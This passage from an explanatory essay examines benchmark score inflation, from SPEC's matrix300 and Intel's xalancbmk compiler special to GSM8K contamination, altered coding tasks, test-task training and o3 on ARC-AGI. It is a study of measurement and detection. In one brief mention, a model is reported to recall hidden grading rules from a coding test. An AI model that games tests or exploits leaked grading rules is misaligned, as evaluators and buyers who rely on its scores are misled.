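SPEC dropped matrix300 from its next suite, SPEC92, released in January 1992. It had included the program partly to exercise a computer's memory system, but blocking had removed most of the memory traffic, and some machines now finished the program in under six seconds. Matrix300's input data were also constants in the source code, a fault it shared with Dhrystone. In SPEC92, every program read its input from a file. The new suite still tested matrix multiplication within other programs. It had 14 floating-point programs instead of 6, so a fivefold gain on one would raise the score by only 12%.

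Case's comparison of scores on the two suites gives some idea of how much this mattered to buyers. IBM's POWERstation 560 scored 40% lower on the new floating-point suite than on the old one, while Sun's SPARCstation 2 scored only 17% lower, so IBM's rating fell by 28% relative to Sun's. Matrix300 could explain much of that drop, because undoing a ninefold gain on one program in six would lower a score by 31%. But the new suite also had nine new floating-point programs, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of blocking. Vendors had reason to prefer the old scores, and Case found that vendors were still quoting them eight months after the new suite came out.

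### Intel's compiler and xalancbmk

CPU2017, which SPEC introduced 25 years after SPEC92, contains 43 benchmarks in four suites. One, xalancbmk, converts documents from XML, a format for structured data, into web pages or plain text. It appears in two suites of whole-number programs, each with ten programs. The "speed" suite measures how quickly a machine finishes one copy of each program, and the "rate" suite measures how much work it does when running many copies at once.

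In early 2024 SPEC added a note to many results from machines with Intel processors, after ruling that Intel's compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up the xalancbmk test through a transformation with "narrow applicability". SPEC would no longer publish results that relied on this transformation. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) was one of the first reports, and the count soon passed 2,600, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*. Most of the results were for Intel's fourth-generation Xeon server processors.

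SPEC did not say how much the optimisation had raised scores. The hardware site Phoronix estimated that it could add 9% to the overall speed score and about 4% to the rate score, according to TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*. Each overall score is a geometric mean across ten programs, and the optimisation affected only one of them, xalancbmk. To raise the speed score by 9%, xalancbmk would have to run about 2.4 times as fast (1.09 to the power 10). To raise the rate score by 4%, it would have to run about 1.5 times as fast.

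Published results can be used to check the larger figure. One of the flagged results, SPEC's *Lenovo Global Technology ThinkSystem SR860 V3* (2023), is for a Lenovo server running 32 threads (parallel streams of instructions). In May 2026 the server maker xFusion tested a newer Intel machine, also with 32 threads, and SPEC (2026) published the result under its ban on the optimisation. The table shows the ratios for five of the ten programs. A higher ratio means a faster run.

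| Program | Lenovo, 2023 (flagged) | xFusion, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| perlbench | 9.96 | 10.7 | +7% |
| gcc | 12.3 | 12.0 | −2% |
| mcf | 23.8 | 24.6 | +3% |
| omnetpp | 9.66 | 12.3 | +27% |
| xalancbmk | 30.8 | 14.5 | −53% |

The newer machine was about 8% faster on average across the first four programs, but less than half as fast on xalancbmk. If xalancbmk had improved in line with the others, the newer machine would have scored about 33 with the old compiler. It scored 14.5, which suggests that the optimisation made the program about 2.3 times as fast and raised the overall score by nearly 9%. The two machines have different processors, and the jump on omnetpp shows that they are not very similar, so the near-perfect match with Phoronix's estimate is partly luck.

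The rate estimate holds up about as well. SPEC (2023) published a flagged score of 282 for an xFusion server with two Xeon Gold 6326 chips. When xFusion tested the same model in October 2024 with a newer compiler and only one chip, it scored 135 (SPEC, 2024). Two chips would give at most about double that, or 270, and the flagged score is 4% higher. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared a different pair of servers, from HPE and Dell, and found the same pattern. The newer, faster chip scored higher on nine of the ten programs but lower on xalancbmk.

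A gain of 130% or 140% on one program is several times larger than the Dhrystone gain, but it raised the overall speed score by only 9% because the score also covered nine other programs. If Intel's compiler had achieved the same gain on three of the ten programs, the score would have risen by about 30%.

Intel told TechRadar that it respected the decision and was "focused on delivering real world workload performance for our customers". It did not dispute the ruling, nor did it explain what the optimisation did or why its engineers had added it. One reader of ServeTheHome's first report suggested an innocent explanation, which was that compiler teams rerun the same tests before every release, so their compilers gradually come to favour whatever helps on those tests. That may well happen, but it does not easily explain SPEC's finding that the compiler relied on knowledge of this program's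 code and data.

### A useful method with too much weight, or a special case

The distortions in the two cases looked similar but misled buyers in different ways. If SPEC had written a fresh version of matrix300, with new code and different matrices, a blocking compiler would have sped that up too. By the definition used for AI tests, blocking therefore caused little or no inflation, and the 17% reflected a real improvement at multiplying matrices. The score was misleading because matrix multiplication made up a tenth of it but a much smaller part of what most customers did with their computers. The remedy was to change the suite, and compiler writers could keep the optimisation.

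Most or all of the gain would presumably have disappeared on a fresh version of xalancbmk. The optimisation depended on the dataset as well as the code, so even a customer who ran the same program on other documents might not have benefited. Nobody outside Intel and SPEC appears to have published the details, and a narrow optimisation can still help some other programs. On SPEC's account, though, it was the same kind of optimisation as Dhrystone's string-copy trick, and changing the weights in the suite would have reduced the false gain without removing it.

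SPEC based its ruling on a rule that anyone who publishes a CPU2017 result is claiming that the methods behind it "improve performance for a class of programs larger than the SPEC CPU 2017 suites". In the same rule, SPEC admitted that it is sometimes hard to tell a legitimate optimisation that happens to help its benchmarks from one that targets only them.

For its next suite, CPU2026, SPEC tried to define more clearly which methods are forbidden. The new rules ban "benchmark specials", which are methods "artificially or narrowly tuned to a SPEC benchmark". A method counts as a special if it recognises the benchmark by name, if the compiler contains pieces of the benchmark's code or data, or if it relies on information that could have come only from the benchmark. A method is cleared if it speeds up an independently written real program by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs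 with the method on and ten with it off. If a method meets both the test for a special and the test for clearance, or neither, SPEC's committee has to weigh less exact signs, such as whether the conditions that trigger the method would plausibly occur in real software.

Blocking would easily pass the rule. Intel's optimisation would fail if SPEC described it correctly. The Dhrystone trick had a negligible benefit for any whole program, but the rules allow the real-world example to be any portion of a program. A determined vendor could therefore look for a short routine that does little except copy constant strings. That one example might be enough to show the required gain, however rarely the routine ran. The rule is therefore less effective against optimisations that have a tiny benefit outside the benchmark than against those that have none.

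SPEC does not object to people studying its programs to make them run faster. ServeTheHome's *The Case for Compilers*, a 2026 article on the new suite, notes that scores tend to rise after a suite comes out, especially in the first months, as compiler developers optimise for it within the rules. Gee and colleagues described the same practice in the 1990s, when compiler writers concentrated on the busiest loops in SPEC's programs. They also reported that some hardware designers chose settings that maximised SPEC scores even when this might slow more realistic work.

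### What SPEC could do, and how long it took

SPEC has powers that no organisation holds over AI tests. Its committee reviews results before publishing them on its website. Vendors can publish independently, but their licence still requires them to follow the rules. Any SPEC member can demand the full record of a test, which the vendor must supply within ten working days. If SPEC suspects a violation, it can require a new test or tell the vendor to make an optimisation more general. It can also remove a program from a suite.

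But SPEC has no independent auditors, and its rules assume that the tester "is honest". In the Intel case, Lenovo, xFusion and other server makers ran the tests, and they may have been honest but unaware of what Intel's compiler was doing. On the Lenovo server, the testers compiled xalancbmk with the same options as the other three C++ programs, and none of the options mentioned it. Disclosing the settings revealed little, because the special case was built into the compiler and switched on automatically. IBM's matrix300 result had been easier to question, because the testers had passed special options to the compiler for matrix300 and one other program.

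The separate scores for each program were more useful. Anyone could see that xalancbmk had the highest ratio of the ten on the Lenovo server, and outsiders could later compare that ratio with results from other compilers. It is unclear how SPEC itself found the problem. Morphy, in *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests*, attributes the discovery to an internal audit, but the note on the results does not mention one.

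Detection was slow. Intel built one of the affected compiler versions in March 2022, and SPEC was still publishing results from it in April 2023. On 29 January 2024, 22 months after the build, SPEC regenerated one of the flagged pages, probably to add the note. By then, Intel had removed the optimisation from a newer version, and its next generation of server chips was on sale. ServeTheHome suspected that SPEC had found the problem well before it told the public.

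SPEC left the scores in its database "for historical reference" and did not publish corrected ones, although several headlines said it had "invalidated" them. The Lenovo server is still listed with a speed score of 15.2 and a warning underneath. Buyers have to calculate for themselves that it would have scored about 14 without the optimisation.

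## AI models on freshly written copies of known tests

SPEC could rule on Intel's compiler because engineers can inspect a compiler's code and compare it with other versions. Whatever a language model has learned about a test is spread across billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably identify which ones are responsible. Researchers therefore look for tuning by comparing the same models' scores on a test and on a new copy written the same way.

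The same method would have exposed Dhrystone's string trick. Anyone could have rerun the program with strings whose lengths varied and were not known until the program ran. The speedup from the trick would have disappeared, while most speedups from ordinary optimisation would have remained. Matching the difficulty of an old set of photographs or word problems exactly is much harder than setting the length of a string. Most disputes about fresh copies are about whether they are as difficult as the originals.

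### The image replications of 2019

The best-known early replication tested image classifiers, models that name the object in a picture. Developers had competed for almost a decade on two public sets of images, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, and they commonly adjusted their models in response to scores on the same images used for the final comparison. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new version of each set to find out how much this had distorted the results.

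The researchers followed the original procedures closely. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the same larger collection, and two graduate students on the team took the role of the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs that had been uploaded to the image-hosting site Flickr in roughly the same years as the originals. They then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to pick out the photographs that showed each category, using nearly the same instructions and screen layout as ImageNet's creators. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 photographs.

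Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The top ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a drop equal to about five years of progress on the test. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. If tuning had caused that whole drop, it would have inflated AlexNet's original score by 28% relative to its score on the new images, about the same as the inflation in Dhrystone scores.

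Recht and colleagues concluded that tuning was probably not the cause. Their argument starts by splitting the drop into parts. Let *A* be a model's measured accuracy on a test, and *P* the accuracy it would have on an endless supply of images chosen in the same way. Then

*A*(old) − *A*(new) = [*A*(old) − *P*(old)] + [*P*(old) − *P*(new)] + [*P*(new) − *A*(new)]

The first bracket is the effect of tuning to the particular images in the old test. The second is the difference in difficulty between images chosen in the two ways. The third is chance variation from drawing the new images, which rarely exceeds one point when there are 10,000 of them. Tuning and difficulty together must therefore account for nearly all of an 11-point drop.

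One model's scores can't separate those two causes, but scores from a decade of models can help. Later developers had seen many more results on the old images, so if tuning were to blame, the newest models should have fallen the furthest. Instead they fell the least. On ImageNet, the scores closely followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

By this formula, a model that scored 60% on the old set would lose about 14 points on the new one, while a model that scored 80% would lose about 11. The line for CIFAR-10 was steeper, with a slope of 1.69. The ranking of the models hardly changed for either dataset, so a developer who picked the model with the highest public score would have picked well.

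The researchers also tested the other explanation, that the new photographs were slightly harder. They recorded what share of the workers had selected each photograph as an example of its category, and used those shares to build three versions of the new ImageNet set. All three contained only correctly labelled photographs from the same pool. On the version that matched the original's selection rates, models scored 12 points lower on average than on the old test. They scored 3 points lower when every photograph had a selection rate of at least 70%, and 2 points higher on the photographs that workers had selected most often. Choosing different correctly labelled photographs therefore changed the average score by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst neural networks in the study that came after AlexNet and its close equivalents.

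This is good evidence that small differences in difficulty can produce a large gap, but it doesn't fully explain the 12 points. The matched version had an average selection rate of 73%, against 71% for the original photographs, so by that measure it should have been no harder. Noise may explain part of the gap. Only about ten workers judged each photograph, so an ambiguous one could get a good rating by luck, and a raw pool of search results contains many ambiguous photographs. If the new images are harder, they must also be harder for models in particular, because people's average accuracy hardly differed between the old and new CIFAR-10 images that were hardest for models. Recht and colleagues also acknowledged that the ranking and the slope would be the same if tuning had raised every model's score by the same amount. Their results are evidence against tuning that grew worse over the years,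 but they don't rule out a constant amount.

### A fresh copy of a grade-school mathematics test

The worry returned with language models, because their training data might include the test questions themselves. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, made a fresh copy of GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems. Their employer, the data-labelling company Scale AI, spent about $180,000 on the new test, GSM1k. Its annotators looked at three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new one that took as many, without help from any language model. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. The team also removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, which left 1,205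 of the original 2,108 problems.

The team checked in several ways that GSM1k matched GSM8K. Annotators shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem identified the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier. The team also tested two models trained on data from before GSM8K came out and found little difference between their scores on the two tests. This last check is weak because one of the models was GPT-2, whose largest version solved fewer than 1% of the problems on either test.

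The table gives results for some of the 63 models. Scores are percentages, and a negative drop means the model did better on the new problems. The last column gives the drop under a second prompt with different worked examples and answer format.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points | Drop, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
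| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B RL | 18.7 | 21.7 | −3.1 | 6.4 |

The largest drop was 8 points, for a small model called Yi-6B-Chat. Because its score was low to begin with, those 8 points amount to inflation of 22%, within the range of the Dhrystone trick. Math-Shepherd lost almost as many points, but its inflation was only about 10%. Only nine models lost more than 5 points, the median model lost 1.7, and eleven did better on the new test. Chance typically shifts the difference between a model's two scores by about 1.6 points, so a 1.7-point drop in a single model is weak evidence that its old score was inflated.

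Patterns across a model family are more convincing than single results. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did better on the old problems than on the new ones in almost every size and release, and Zhang and colleagues found a weaker form of this pattern in the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families. The frontier models of the day, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, showed almost no drop on the new problems under the main prompt.

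The last column of the table gives a reason not to read too much into any one figure. DeepSeek-Math did 3 points better on the new problems under the first prompt and 6 points worse under the second. Its GSM8K score also rose from 19% to 76% between the two prompts, probably because the automatic grader had been rejecting correct answers in the wrong format. A faulty test harness can hide score inflation or make it appear where there is none. The drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank by almost two-thirds when the prompt changed, while Math-Shepherd's stayed the same.

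### Why some models dropped and others did not

Frontier developers may have been more careful to keep GSM8K out of their training data, or their models may have seen the questions but been good enough at arithmetic to solve them without that help. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data only for its largest model. If they are right, contamination inflates a score mainly when a model can't yet do the task, since a model that would get 93% of new problems right can gain little from having memorized the test.

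To test whether contamination caused the drops, the researchers calculated the probability that each model assigns to the exact text of the GSM8K test, since a model tends to assign a higher probability to text it was trained on. Models that assigned the test a higher probability did tend to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, which accounts for about 13% of the variation in the models' ranks. (The paper's abstract labels the 0.36 as *r*², while the analysis reports it as the correlation itself.)

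Math-Shepherd and the Llemma models were exceptions. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but gave the old questions a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it against a second model that graded each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this grader passed on information about what GSM8K solutions look like, even if the questions never appeared in the training data. The Llemma models gave the questions a high probability but had almost no drop. Their developers, who published the training data, had found a few GSM8K questions in it, so a little contamination evidently does not always inflate a score.

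Developers could also have produced the drops by using GSM8K to choose among candidate models, or by training on similar questions, though such training may also raise the score on a fresh copy. Even the models with the largest drops could solve many of the new problems. Phi-2 solved just over half of them, about as many as a Llama 2 model 25 times its size. A buyer who relied on Phi-2's public score would have overestimated its score on the new problems by 6 points, which is unwelcome but a much smaller error than if the model had only memorised answers.

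### Altered questions and recent models

GSM8K is now too easy to show much inflation in a strong model's score. For GPT-4o, even a perfect score would have been only 8% too high. Smaller models' scores can still be inflated by more than that. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) changed the names and numbers in GSM8K problems and found that accuracy fell by 4.6 points for a Qwen2.5 model, 1.8 for a Gemma 3 model and 0.7 for a Llama 3.1 model. These drops are similar to those on GSM1k, but they come from only 100 problem templates, and the altered problems may also have been in the models' training data.

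Altering existing questions is much cheaper than commissioning new ones, and researchers have recently applied the method to harder tests. DeepSWE is a set of 113 long programming tasks from the company Datacurve. According to the research group Epoch AI, its creators wrote the tasks from scratch and kept them out of the public code projects they concern, to limit contamination. In October 2026 Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code in 89 of those tasks and updates the grading to match. One change requires lowercase filenames. They found that the changes sharply lowered many models' scores.

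A month later, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the comparison on two new Chinese models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 75.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 62.5% at the altered ones. Kimi-K3.1-Pro succeeded in 83.8% and 68.0%. Dividing each drop by the score on the altered tasks gives 21% and 23%, which is as large as the Dhrystone gain. Unlike Yi-6B-Chat, whose figure was 22%, both models do well on the test.

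These drops may not be entirely inflation, because an altered task is not quite a fresh copy. The rerun didn't test human programmers or older models to check whether the changes had made the tasks harder. A model may fail because it has learned what the original task required and delivers that instead, which would be inflation. It may also fail because it tends to overlook small, unusual instructions in any task, even one it has never seen. The comparison also covers only 89 tasks, so chance could account for several points of each drop. Separate evidence that Kimi-K3.1-Pro recalls hidden grading rules from a different coding test makes inflation more plausible for that model, but it doesn't show how much of the 15.8-point drop is inflation.

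Models score lower after many kinds of changes to test questions that have no obvious connection to tuning. *Brittlebench* (2026) altered questions without changing their meaning, for example by adding typing errors, and found that such changes could lower average performance by as much as 21%. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's performance on MMLU by about 2%. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a piece of irrelevant information to graduate economics problems without changing the correct answers. Accuracy fell by about 12 points, and models with a reasoning mode, which work through a problem before answering, did no better than those without one.

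A drop of 13 to 16 points on altered coding tasks is therefore hard to interpret on its own. The missing comparison would apply the same kinds of changes to new, unpublished tasks. If models lost 12 points there too, only the other 1 to 4 points of the drop on DeepSWE would be inflation, but nearly the whole drop would be inflation if they lost nothing on the new tasks.

Regularly replacing the test avoids this problem. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes ArxivRollBench, a series of private tests, each built from six months of new research papers. Every edition uses the same procedure, which cuts the papers into fragments, filters out poor ones and turns the rest into tasks such as filling a gap or reordering shuffled text. A model that finished training before the papers appeared can't have seen them. However, the subject matter changes with each edition,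 so a lower score may only mean that the new papers were harder to reconstruct.

Since 2024, the largest reported gaps have moved from small models on grade-school arithmetic to much stronger models on long programming tasks. The evidence has also become harder to interpret, because Zhang's team worked hard to match the difficulty of its two tests, while the recent studies mostly alter old questions and have no equivalent check. The recent studies don't overturn the finding that frontier models had almost no score inflation on GSM8K. But that finding came from an easy test that those models had nearly mastered, and it may be weak evidence about tests on which they still have a lot to gain.

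### Humanity's First Exam

Some of the strongest recent models make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently 18 models answer such questions. Their exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three close variants, which might rename the people involved or rearrange a picture. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Every model tried each question six times, without tools.

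The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The stricter measure gives a model credit for a family of four questions only if it would answer each one correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in a row. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86%, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The formula makes the stricter measure very unforgiving. If a model gets *c* of its six attempts at a question right, the chance that four attempts drawn at random from the six are all correct is

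C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. Six correct attempts give 1, but five give only 5/15, or one third. The score for a family is the product of these chances for its four questions, so a single mistake in 24 attempts cuts it from 100% to 33%. In fact, if a model had a 97% chance of success on every attempt, independently of the others, it would manage 16 in a row only 61% of the time. The best models do much better than that because their mistakes cluster on a few questions.

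The 97% and 86% scores come from the same attempts at the same questions, all of which Kelly and colleagues wrote for the exam, so the 11-point difference is not a drop on a fresh copy. The second score is lower because it requires more successes, as it would be for any model that sometimes makes mistakes, including one whose developer had never looked at a benchmark.

The pattern of mistakes doesn't suggest tuning either. If the models had learned the original questions, they would have done clearly worse on the variants. Among the top 12 models, originals and variants were about equally hard, and the original was the most-failed question in about a quarter of the families with failures, as expected by chance. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. A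 model that had memorised an answer should give it fairly reliably. Most of the wrong answers (73%) came from misperceiving an image, for example by miscounting objects.

In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. These mistakes look like overfamiliarity with the original puzzles. Overfamiliarity could also explain some of the failures on altered coding tasks. But famous riddles are all over the internet, so a model can learn them too well even if no developer tuned it to a test.

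The exam's figures are also a limited guide to reliability in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed it at least once. This makes the exam harder for models than a random collection of easy questions. Four people tried each original question in the final set, though not 16 times in a row, and their average accuracy was 91%, below that of the best models on a single try.

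The exam could still become a good test for tuning. The team published 112 questions, chosen to represent the whole set, and kept the other 432 private. Both parts came from the same writers and went through the same filters and checks, so they should match in difficulty better than almost any copy written years later. If future models do clearly better on the public questions than on the private ones, the difference will directly measure how inflated the public scores are.

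## Training on the kind of question a test asks

A new version of a test, with different questions of the same type, can be used to detect a model that has learned the original questions, but not one that has practised that type of question, because the practice helps just as much on the new version. Suppose one student has learned the answers to a multiple-choice science exam, and another has worked through thousands of multiple-choice science questions from other sources. If the school switches to a new set of questions at the last minute, only the first student loses their advantage.

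The first student's advantage corresponds to contamination and the second's to test-task training. A developer can train a model on test tasks while taking care to avoid contamination. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 practice tasks for models that work through a computer's command line. The researchers compared every task with 3,251 questions from 12 groups of benchmarks, including GSM8K and three versions of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. They looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and questions with similar meanings. Even if they found no matches, the comparison would not show how much of a model's Terminal-Bench score comes from having practised tasks of that kind.

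Training on the kind of question a test asks therefore does not inflate scores in the sense used for GSM1k. It can still mislead people who take the score as a sign of broader ability, or who compare a model trained this way with one that was not.

### Giving every model the same practice

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) estimated how much of the difference between models comes from practice on the kind of question a test asks. They tested 56 base models, which had been pretrained but, as far as their developers' reports show, not fine-tuned. The largest had 70 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. They mainly used the multiple-choice questions of MMLU and the math word problems of GSM8K.

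The researchers split the models at November 2023 because developers' reports from around that time onward mention practices that could amount to training on the test task. The developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 added examples of instructions and responses to their pretraining data. The StableLM 2 team rewrote some of its data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the mix of pretraining data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking how different mixes affected benchmark scores.

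Newer models might also score higher because their developers spent more on training them. To allow for this, the researchers estimated each model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining, as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens would need about 8.4 × 10²² operations. They then fitted this formula to the scores:

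accuracy = *r* + *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN*

*r* is the accuracy a model would get by guessing, which is 25% on MMLU. *C* is training compute. Once log *C* passes a threshold *c*, accuracy rises linearly with slope *α*. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead over older models with the same compute.

That lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the newer models led by only 0.5 points on each test, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some older models that had been scoring no better than guessing gained more than ten points, while the newer ones gained little by comparison, as one would expect if they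 had already been trained on similar material.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether practice alone could produce such a lead. Using only older models, they gave copies one pass through the practice material. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead over the older ones. When both groups then received the full practice, the difference shrank to 0.6 points on each test.

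The practice did not erase all the differences between models, since those with more training compute still scored higher. After the practice, the share of variation in scores that the formula explained rose from 94% to 99% on MMLU and from 90% to 96% on GSM8K. It is harder to say what the practice taught, but working through 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches a model some mathematics. The newer models may therefore really have been 19 points better at word problems before the older ones caught up. The experiment explains where their lead came from but does not show that it was fake.

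*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), a later study with a different design, fits this account. It found that the best scores models reach after fine-tuning and similar training rise steadily with compute, while scores straight after pretraining often do not. Pretrained models came close to the best fine-tuned ones on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but scored well below them on difficult mathematics and on following instructions. However, developers chose how to train the fine-tuned models, so the study does not directly test the effect of equal practice.

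### Knowledge and exam technique

For MMLU, the researchers could separate knowledge from skill at multiple-choice questions. In the usual format, the prompt lists four answers and the model picks one. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester checks which of the four answers the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. With cloze prompts, the newer models' lead fell to less than one point. The questions and correct answers were the same, so most of the lead came from handling a list of options better. Some small models, for instance, strongly tend to choose option A.

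Changing the format could also create a lead. Testers normally use cloze prompts for ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and the newer models had almost no lead on either. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. Training every model on the MMLU practice questions then removed almost all of the difference. If the newer models had memorised the answers, their lead should not have depended so heavily on the format.

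Practice also changed which models looked best. Before it, the Qwen 1.5 models beat the Llama 2 models at similar compute, and the Pythia models, whose training data probably contained little test-like material, did no better than guessing at any size. After it, all three families scored nearly the same at similar compute, so Pythia's original scores had badly understated how well it could do with a little fine-tuning. On MMLU, after 64,000 practice questions, older models began to beat guessing at about 1/23 of the compute they had needed before.

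The effect on apparent progress was similar. Once all models had been trained on the kind of question the test asks, the improvement since November 2023 in the best accuracy available for a given amount of training compute shrank to about a sixth of its original size. But this measure leaves out reductions in the cost of running a model. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B with similar training compute, and it is much cheaper to run because it has about a ninth as many parameters.

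These leads can be as large as the Dhrystone gain. If an older model scores 45% on MMLU, a newer one with the same compute would score about 52%, a relative gain of 16%. If an older model scores 40% on GSM8K, a newer one would score 59%, a relative gain of 48%. A buyer who wants a model to solve word problems would get most of the GSM8K gain, but a buyer who wants a model that knows more about law or biology would get very little of the MMLU gain.

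The study covers fairly small models, partly because the calculation requires token counts that frontier developers rarely publish. The researchers also found similar patterns on five tests harder than MMLU and GSM8K, and in 36 models fine-tuned for instructions or chat, not just in base models.

### OpenAI's o3 and the ARC-AGI puzzles

Developers rarely disclose training on a test's tasks when they report a headline result, but OpenAI did so in December 2024 for a preview of its reasoning model o3. The test was ARC-AGI-1, which is unrelated to ARC Challenge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule because the test's creator, François Chollet, wanted to measure how well a system handles problems it could not prepare for. The nonprofit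 ARC Prize Foundation runs the test and publishes 400 training puzzles, but keeps others back for scoring.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), OpenAI said it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training set, or 300 puzzles. The preview solved 75.7% of 100 puzzles that ARC Prize had not published, whereas GPT-4o had scored 5% on the benchmark. With about 172 times as much computing, the preview solved 87.5%. The rules allowed training on the public puzzles, which exist to teach the format. But ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without that training, so it could not tell how much the 300 puzzles had helped.

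The preview also did better on 400 other public puzzles than on the unpublished ones, by 7 points with the smaller computing budget and 4 points with the larger one. Chance alone typically shifts a gap like this by 4 or 5 points when one set has only 100 puzzles, and the two sets may not be equally hard, so the gap is weak evidence that the public puzzles had leaked into the training data.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 solved 41% of the unpublished puzzles at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). OpenAI had not trained this version directly on ARC-AGI, although other public data in its training probably included some of the puzzles. If training on the 300 puzzles explained the whole difference between the preview and this version at medium, it would have raised the preview's score from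 53% to 75.7%, a relative increase of 43%.

That calculation assumes nothing else changed, but several things did. The released o3 was a different model that could process images and that OpenAI had adapted for chat and other products. OpenAI said users could not get the preview's level of computing. More computing raised each model's score by 12 points, the preview's with its larger budget and the released model's between its low and medium settings. Even the medium score is slightly uncertain, because the model returned no answer for 7 of the 100 puzzles and the foundation marked those as wrong. At the high setting, the model answered only 37 puzzles and got 82% of them right, but these were probably easier than average.

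To find out what the 300 puzzles contributed, OpenAI would have to test versions of the same model trained with and without them, on the same computing budget. No such comparison appears to be public. Test conditions have continued to make ARC-AGI scores hard to interpret. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the third version of the test with one harness and 98.6% with another that preserved its reasoning between requests, both at maximum effort.

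### Practice puzzles by the million

Three hundred puzzles is very little practice by current standards. A developer can ask a model to invent new puzzles, solve them and check the solutions automatically, then train it on the successful reasoning and repeat. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that this loop can produce millions of puzzles. With that many, even an unpublished puzzle may closely resemble one the model has practised, so keeping test puzzles private no longer guarantees that they are new to the model.

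The foundation believes that frontier models have had this kind of dense practice on the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not their developers intended it. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving puzzles given as plain numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the standard ARC-AGI colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the test. Gemini's training data must have included ARC-AGI material, but this could have been the published puzzles and discussion of them rather than millions of imitations. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that they could not tell whether the exposure was deliberate or measure how much it helped.

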